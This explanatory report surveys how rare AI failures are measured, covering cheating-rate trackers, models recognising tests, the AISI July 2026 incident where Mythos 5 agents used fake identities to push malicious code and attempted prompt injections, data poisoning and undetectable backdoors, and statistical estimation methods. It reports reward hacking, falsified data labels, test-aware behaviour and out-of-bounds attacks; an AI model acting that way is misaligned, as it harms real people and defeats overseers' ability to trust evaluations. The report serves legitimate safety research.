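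The rehearsal found no case in the worst category, in which misbehaviour forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about one in 18,000 turns, if the monitor catches every case. An agent service handling a million such turns a day could still have 55 cases a day without contradicting this result. The rehearsal also covered only one turn per task, so it could not show mistakes that build up over later turns. OpenAI warns that the results do not directly measure safety outside the company, because its employees' work differs from its customers'.

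### Passing by cheating

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that models reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. Reward hacking can start in training, where a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it by any means. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them, so they had not misunderstood what people wanted.

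When a model exploits a loophole in a test, the scoring program records the failure as a success, which is worse for counting failures than a grader that misses a few. The American standards agency NIST has warned evaluators that they increasingly have to think about loopholes in their own tasks.

Some evaluators now measure how often models cheat. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. It funds these tests itself but also does private work for AI developers. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. Three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1 percent. At the high end, Fakti's *Some AI Models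 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent.

Differences this large are useful to someone choosing between models, but they are not rates of cheating in real use. Those rates depend on both how often a model gets a chance to cheat and how often it takes that chance. The tracker measures only the second, in 25 situations built to offer a chance. If a chance arises in one real task in 1,000, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 8 tasks per million and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 628. If it arises in one task in ten, both figures are a hundred times higher. Gray Swan believes that agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work, in which case even GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent would lead to a lot of cheating. It says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

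Even the ranking may not carry over to other situations. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has a rival test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least on it, at 11 percent, and that the next best model scored 39 percent. On Gray Swan's tracker, the same Claude model cheated less than half as often as on CheatBench, yet four OpenAI models cheated even less. The two tests may have covered different OpenAI versions, but they also give models different opportunities to cheat. The wording of instructions matters too. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that an instruction as plain as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating.

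### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators usually detect it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they count only the cases in which the model mentions being tested.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's summary, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the maximum, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16 percent chance of seeing Astra do this even once. Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial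 evidence about the model in either direction, because the model was so often aware of being evaluated and Apollo had only three days for testing.

Tests can miss rare failures if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use. If it recognised half of its tests at random and always behaved well in those, the measured failure rate would be half the true rate, and testers could compensate by running twice as many tests. But recognition is unlikely to be random. A convincing opportunity for a catastrophe is harder to stage than an ordinary office task, so models may recognise the most important tests most easily. If a model recognised every test of a certain kind and behaved differently because of it, more tests of that kind would not show how it behaves in use.

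More realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's rehearsal with its employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of cases. When OpenAI excluded every case in which Astra or its predecessor showed this awareness, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags than the older model. So awareness that the models expressed does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might explain some of it.

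Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that believes it is in a toy environment may be careless in ways it would not be with real people's property. In the summer of 2026, British evaluators had to consider whether this had happened in one of their own tests.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent works through a range by itself over many steps, for example to find protected data. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new range with an old one in 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did 35.

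AISI's *Incident Report* calls the conditions "deliberately permissive". AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to know the most that the models could do. The public cannot buy either model in that configuration.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then reviewed the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

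In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, some of them harmful, and attempted prompt injections against other AI systems. An agent in one run left public messages offering to collaborate, with accounts and materials that agents in later runs found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it safely in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

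No one had told the agents to deceive anybody. AISI's explanation is that they pursued a hard task persistently and nobody had told them to leave the outside world alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The misbehavior was discovered through general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. An evaluator who checked only whether the agents solved the challenge could have missed it.

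Ten runs out of 122 is 8 percent. If the runs had been independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for these models on this task, under these conditions, would be roughly 4 to 15 percent. The true uncertainty is wider because some agents used what others had left behind. The 19 actions are an even worse basis for a rate, since most came from one agent's sustained effort. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) similarly calls the two models' totals, 17 against 2, "a count, not a rate". Counting runs is somewhat better and gives 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI has not shown that the two models faced matching conditions. None of these fractions applies to ordinary customers, whose models have working filters and are seldom told to break into a network. The incident does establish that such behaviour can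 happen without anyone asking for it.

Other tests of similar behaviour have produced very different rates. A week before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), so the rate was about one in 47,000. The test environments were meant to be sealed off from the internet, so in most runs the model probably had no opportunity to gain such access.

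AISI later simulated the same temptation for GPT-6 Astra, without a real network. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In OpenAI's test, which placed tempting but forbidden targets beside very hard cyber problems, the model made no such attacks.

| Test | Runs | Runs with out-of-bounds behaviour | Share |
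|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges, seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations | 141,006 | 3 | 0.002% |
| AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra, internet not mentioned | 499 | 60 | 12% |
| AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra, internet ruled out | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

The last two rows are for the same model and differ only in the instructions, yet the rate changes thirtyfold. An evaluator who had used the stricter instructions and run 100 samples would most likely have seen no failures.

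To find out whether the agents thought their victims were real, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for AISI, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less pronounced results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

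This advice is compatible with Apollo's caution about low rates. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a test may behave differently elsewhere, and a model that attacks because it wrongly believes that no real people are involved could make the same mistake outside a test. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Its newer models also did better in a simulated replay. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested, and only an improvement from better training could be relied on in use.

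### Failures that wait for a trigger

The failures described so far appear in some fraction of realistic tests, however small. By contrast, a backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase.

Random testing has almost no chance of finding a well-chosen backdoor trigger. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ strings of ten letters and digits, counting capitals separately, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 27 million years. Testing on ordinary traffic does no better, because the trigger never occurs there until the attacker supplies it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, one of which would not appear in a developer's own tests, such as the name of a particular company.

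An attacker can plant a backdoor without breaking into the developer's computers. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public internet, so an attacker can publish documents that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour and wait for the developer to collect them, a method called data poisoning. Researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. A hundred such documents did not work reliably, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger.

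People had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make big models harder to poison. But in the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison even the largest model, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of its training data. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. That goes further than the experiment, which planted a harmless behaviour in models that were small by the standards of leading developers. There is at least one case outside the laboratory, though. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this let users get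 past the model's safeguards.

Some backdoors cannot be found by any feasible test, as Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their first result applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that a dishonest company trains for a client. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company has chosen. Otherwise, it answers exactly as the unaltered model would.

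A tester who found one input on which the altered and honest models differ would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. No one has proved that such functions exist, but much of the security of the internet depends on them. The proof also assumes that the tester has limited computing time and can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. Someone who could inspect the model's internals might notice the signature check.

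The second result rules out that last option, but only for certain simple models. In the main example, the learning method starts from random numbers ("random Fourier features"), and the company follows the method except that it secretly chooses those numbers to suit its purpose. An inspector can then examine the whole model and its training data and still have no feasible way to tell it from one trained honestly, provided that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. A classifier that withstands small malicious changes to its inputs can therefore be indistinguishable from one in which every input has a slightly altered version that the classifier gets wrong.

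The two proofs rule out a general method of certifying a classifier by questioning it, however many questions the tester asks. They do not imply that any model on the market has such a backdoor. Both assume that the dishonest party controls the training, which requires much more access than planting 250 documents, and the second does not cover the large networks behind chatbots. A client who wants to exclude such backdoors needs evidence about how the company made the model, including its training data and, in the second case, the source of its random numbers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof records of training data, tighter security around training, inspection of the finished model and monitoring in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

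## Can the probability of a failure nobody has seen be estimated?

If a model gives 3,000 answers without a failure, the rule of three rules out failure rates above one in 1,000, but the test can't distinguish a model that fails once in 100,000 answers from one that fails once in 100 million. Researchers have tried to learn more from tests of this size by also measuring how close a model comes to failing. Some extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskier ones that wider use will bring. Others steer the test towards failures and then correct the estimated failure rate to account for the steering.

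### How far plain counting goes

Developers can observe more failures directly before they try to estimate the probability of unseen ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of rehearsal that OpenAI ran with GPT-6 Astra, but using real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models instead of employees' coding tasks.

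The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI measured after release. The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the measured rate was 35.2. Their forecasts for that model were no better overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor, largely because many of the rates had barely changed. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

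Williams and colleagues expected that counting cases would detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003 percent of conversations, or one in 33,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion queries a day would still fail 30,000 times a day.

### What a refusal can hide

One answer to a query shows only whether the model failed that time. If a tester repeats the query many times, the share of bad answers estimates the query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a bad answer on any one try.

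In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it chose words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

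Two queries that a model has refused every time may carry very different risks. A method that can measure those risks can extrapolate from them even if the test produced no failures.

### Extending the line

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by Anthropic researchers and co-authors, turns this into a method for predicting three properties of a large deployment from a small test. "Worst-query risk" is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment's *n* queries. "Behaviour frequency" is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50 percent. "Aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once. If the elicitation probabilities are *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

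All three depend mainly on the riskiest queries, and a small test contains few of those. A test of 1,000 queries will include about one from the riskiest thousandth and probably none from the riskiest hundred-thousandth. The method therefore has to predict how quickly the top elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

It first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise all sit next to zero. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

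ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Let *Q* be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, so that *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*. Then ln(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*. Since ln(1/*n*) is −ln *n*, the solution is

*Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−*Q*)). The paper prints the solution with the sign of *b* reversed, which anyone reusing the formula should correct.

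Because the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast is that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Riskiest query in | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability |
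|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A tester who put each of the 1,000 queries to the model once would almost certainly not have seen the harmful answer. But the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 queries is that at least one of them will produce the harmful answer about once in every 60 times it is asked.

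The result is sensitive to its inputs. If the second measurement were one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the last forecast would fall from 1.7 to 0.6 percent. An actual fit uses ten points instead of two, which reduces this sensitivity, but all ten come from the part of the test with the fewest queries.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three patterns. Under one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a high value falls in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues chose this pattern partly by analogy with training. A language model's average error on new text, which is also measured as −ln *p*, falls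 predictably as developers use more computing power, and searching through more queries for the worst one is a little like doing more optimisation. The analogy makes the choice plausible, but it still has to be tested against data.

### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each chemical or question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which are the versions before any training to be a helpful assistant. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared these forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

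The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The bell curve's were off by 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The line forecast too low a risk 34 percent of the time and the bell curve 72 percent, and a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value.

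The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, although 72 percent of the forecasts over all settings were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually roughly right but occasionally wrong by a factor of thousands, and its users get no warning when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

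The line's advantage over the bell curve was larger for behaviour frequency. The line was off by a factor of about six on average and the bell curve by a factor of thousands, because a small error in the height of the tail causes a huge error in how many queries cross a threshold. For aggregate risk, the line was off by a factor of about 20 and the bell curve by a factor of about 300. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to work, because many small chances add up.

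Most of these results concern a proxy for the real danger. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of one exact sentence without sampling it. Jones and colleagues mostly did this for a single sentence containing the key fact about a substance. The calculation takes little compute and can measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling, but it misses the many other ways a model could state the same fact. Angell and colleagues identify this reliance on handcrafted proxies as the method's main limitation.

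In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers per query where successes were scarce. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of three when the highest value in the test was used as the forecast. In cases where the true worst-query risk exceeded 50 percent but no query in the test did, the forecasts predicted this three times out of four.

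That result is better and uses a more realistic measure, but the problem is easier. With 100 answers per query, a tester will usually see no bad answers whether the elicitation probability is one in 10,000 or one in a billion. The fit requires queries that have succeeded at least once, so this version forecasts how much worse a known failure will get. A tester would have to collect ten billion answers to measure elicitation probabilities of one in a million for 1,000 queries, with about ten bad answers for each.

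The researchers also forecast failures that involve no attacker. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as legal or medical assistant. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about 15 percent, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But the probability of choosing one of two options is much easier to predict than a probability of one in a billion, and a model may choose differently on a questionnaire than when it has real tools.

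No forecast covered much more than a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a service with a billion a day is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. But a straight line, extended far enough, predicts that every model will face a query that almost always works. In the example above, the riskiest query in a billion would work 45 percent of the time. If some safeguard stops every query from working more than, say, one time in 100, the true curve flattens and the line will overestimate the risk. If a small group of unusual queries works far better than the rest, the test may contain none of them, and the line will then underestimate it. When Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries, they noticed that the forecasts were slightly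 too high and that the error grew the further they extrapolated.

### Sampling where the failures are

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, defined "low-probability estimation". The task is to estimate the chance that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, for an input drawn at random from a precisely specified distribution, when that chance is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Jones and colleagues instead predict what a larger set of queries will contain.

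Importance sampling, which is much older than language models, is one way to estimate the probability of a rare failure. The tester draws from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If *D*(*x*) is the ordinary probability of a case *x* and *G*(*x*) is its probability under the altered distribution, each failure counts as *D*(*x*)/*G*(*x*) instead of 1. Suppose a failure has a one in a million chance of occurring, and the tester makes every failing case 500,000 times more likely. About half of 1,000 samples will then fail. Each failure counts as 1/500,000, so the average is 500 × 1/500,000 ÷ 1,000, which is one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need several million draws for even a rough estimate.

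On average, the method gives the correct probability, provided the altered distribution can produce every kind of failure. If it hardly ever produces one kind, most runs will miss that kind and give an estimate that is too low, and the results won't show the error.

Angell and colleagues sampled answers from an altered version of the model, an "unsafe twin" that answers harmful requests much more readily. A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations, and earlier research had found a direction in those activations that largely governs whether a chatbot refuses. The researchers made the twin by weakening the activations' component along that direction. They then reweighted the twin's answers by how likely the original model was to give them. A twin that is too different from the original produces very uneven weights, so they mixed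 the two models, or had the twin write only the first few words and the original finish.

The estimates agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This makes the ten billion answers in the earlier calculation look like less of an obstacle, and Angell and colleagues propose using their method to improve the inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. They also report some much smaller values, down to five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. Their brute-force check used 10,000 answers per request, so it could not confirm estimates that small.

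The researchers also tested forecasting on 7,725 reworded versions of 309 harmful requests. Estimates based on 30 percent of these versions predicted the worst cases among the other 70 percent well. This was an easy test because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and, if the split was random, both groups would contain rewordings of the same requests.

### Estimating without finding a failure

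Wu and Hilton altered the inputs instead, and used much smaller models, with one, two and four layers, where a leading chatbot has many dozens. They tested eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. A "failure" meant that the model's most likely next token, a word or piece of a word, was one particular token. This failure is harmless, but they could measure how often it happened and check their estimates against the result. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find such rare failures reliably.

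The two importance-sampling methods favored inputs that made the target token more likely. To find them, they used the model's gradients, which indicate how its output would change if each input token changed. One method adjusted each position in the text separately and did better on the smaller models. The other moved from one whole text to another by replacing one token at a time, and did better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens matter more.

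Both methods must find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave like random numbers. Wu and Hilton wanted methods that apply the same kind of reasoning to a network's inner workings.

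Quadratic logit decomposition works on the activations in the last layer, which fully determine the next token. It splits the activations from each input into two parts, one along a direction that makes the target token more likely and the other containing the rest. It then pairs the first part from every input with the second part from every other, which turns 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion synthetic combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token. A sorting step avoids checking them one by one.

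A meteorologist could use the same method to estimate how often a day is both extremely hot and extremely windy. A year has only 365 days, but pairing each day's temperature with every day's wind speed gives 133,225 hypothetical days. The estimate is good if heat and wind are independent, but too high if hot days tend to be still. Wu and Hilton choose the two parts so that they are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at their extremes.

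In their tests, importance sampling outperformed this decomposition, which outperformed ordinary sampling. They remained more interested in the decomposition because of its possible use in training. A developer can reduce a failure's probability by training the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, that amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. The decomposition needs no bad inputs, so it might reduce failures that no search has found.

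### Reaching rare events in steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. The tester needs a score that measures how close each case is to failing. They start with, say, 1,000 random cases, keep the half that came closest, and copy those to get back to 1,000. They change each copy at random, rejecting any change that drops its score below the level already reached. Repeating this moves the group towards failure. Each round keeps half the cases, so after thirty rounds the group represents cases with a probability of (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion. "Adaptive" versions set each level from the scores instead of fixing it in advance.

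Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to commercial models from early 2026. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's answers, not access to its internals. They studied one kind of failure, extremely long answers, which waste computing power and money, and used answer length as the score. In each round, they kept the top tenth instead of the top half.

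A run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting shows how the method works. The longest tenth of answers to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 878 tokens. Among new prompts whose answers stayed above that level, the longest tenth reached at least 1,719 tokens, and in the next round 8,118. Of the last group, whose answers all stayed above 8,118 tokens, about a third passed the target of 20,000. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000, using 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3 percent and took only 1,900 prompts. In nearly all of its runaway answers, hidden reasoning used up the entire token allowance before any visible text appeared.

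These estimates are for current kinds of commercial system, which is progress from Wu and Hilton's four-layer models. But the events are not very rare, and a test of 10,000 prompts would have found both without splitting. Eshra and colleagues found good agreement between their estimates and direct sampling in four cases on open models, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

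Excessive length is also an unusually easy failure to study, because an answer of 8,000 tokens is clearly partway to one of 20,000. There is no such natural scale for how close an answer comes to giving a recipe for a nerve agent. A tester could have another model grade partial help, but refusals that differ only in tone may be equally far from a recipe.

### Which way to be wrong

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's small models, but searched over activations instead of texts. Text can only change by whole tokens, while activations vary smoothly, so the sampler can take small steps. It scores activations by how far the target token falls short of being the model's most likely output. To keep the activations realistic, it draws them from a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.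 The fit is approximate, and the sampler may reach activations that no actual text would produce.

Whether this was an improvement depends on how the errors are scored. Wu and Hilton used Itakura–Saito loss, which is *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the loss penalizes underestimates more. It becomes infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often gives zero because it finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody auditing a real system has the true probabilities, since those are what the audit is trying to find.

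One proposed loss, for a true probability *T* and an estimate *E*, is the integral of (*t* − *T*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) from *T* to *E*. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to guess low than high. At α = 1.5, the two are about equally bad. At α = 2, with ε removed, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

With α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the decomposition beat splitting without becoming more accurate, because the larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily and the decomposition tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. Importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, a weakness that Wu and Hilton's adjustment had partly hidden.

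Safety auditors may well prefer the method that tends to overestimate the failure rate. Suppose a failure's true rate is one in a billion and they estimate one in 100 million. The developer might then add safeguards or accept a delay that it did not need. If the true rate is one in a million and they estimate one in a billion, a service with a billion queries a day will have about 1,000 failures a day when its owner expected one. When the failure is a fatal drug dose, underestimating the rate is far worse than overestimating it. When the failure only wastes computing time, repeated false alarms might do more harm than the failures.

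But a tendency to overestimate is weaker than an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu observed this tendency on average in small models, and it isn't guaranteed for a particular failure in a larger one. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. Even the benchmark's "true" values are uncertain for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

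### What the estimates take for granted

All these numbers depend on the inputs chosen. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts by picking random points in a small model's internal map of words and taking the nearest tokens. This produces strings that no customer would type. When they used a different model's map, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. One open model from Nvidia overran in 55 percent of cases with one set of prompts and 0.9 percent with another. They therefore offer their figures as a way to compare models under identical conditions, not as rates in real use.

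Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. The most effective rephrasing of one question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. An estimate for a single query is therefore a poor guide to the risk from people who ask the same thing in their own words.

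The problem looks manageable for ordinary use of an established product. Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by using an earlier model's conversations from the error caused by imperfectly imitating the product's software and tools. With a perfect imitation, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so how people used the earlier model was a fair guide to how they used the later one. A developer launching a new kind of product has no earlier conversations to use.

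Estimating the probability of a rare failure is harder for agents, because each step changes what the agent sees next. Angell and colleagues describe how importance sampling could extend to conversations of several turns, using a simulated user, but they do not test it. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating the tools that agents use, but only for failures common enough to count directly. To estimate the probability of an action like those in AISI's incident, where an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real project, a tester would need a realistic simulated environment and a measure of how close the agent had come to such an act.

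The methods also rely on near misses. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from queries that come close to causing a failure, and splitting reaches failures by way of intermediate cases that nearly fail. A planted backdoor may produce no near misses. If a model behaves perfectly until it sees one ten-character trigger, strings that share nine of the characters may have no effect, and the forecast from a million ordinary queries would be falsely reassuring.

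Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of catastrophe over a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model might encounter. In principle this would cover backdoors and attackers as well as accidents. But a random ten-character string matches a given trigger about once in 8 × 10¹⁷ tries, and the small-model benchmark only tests probabilities down to one in a billion. The estimate would have to be accurate at probabilities hundreds of millions of times smaller than any that researchers have been able to check.

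The forecasts for dangerous chemicals also do not describe a determined attacker. The 100,000 queries for each substance came from one fixed instruction, and none used the model's reply to an earlier query. Jones and colleagues state that they did not study people who adapt. Someone who reads each refusal and changes the next attempt is no longer sampling from the distribution behind the forecast, and may find in 50 tries a query that random sampling would not produce in a billion.

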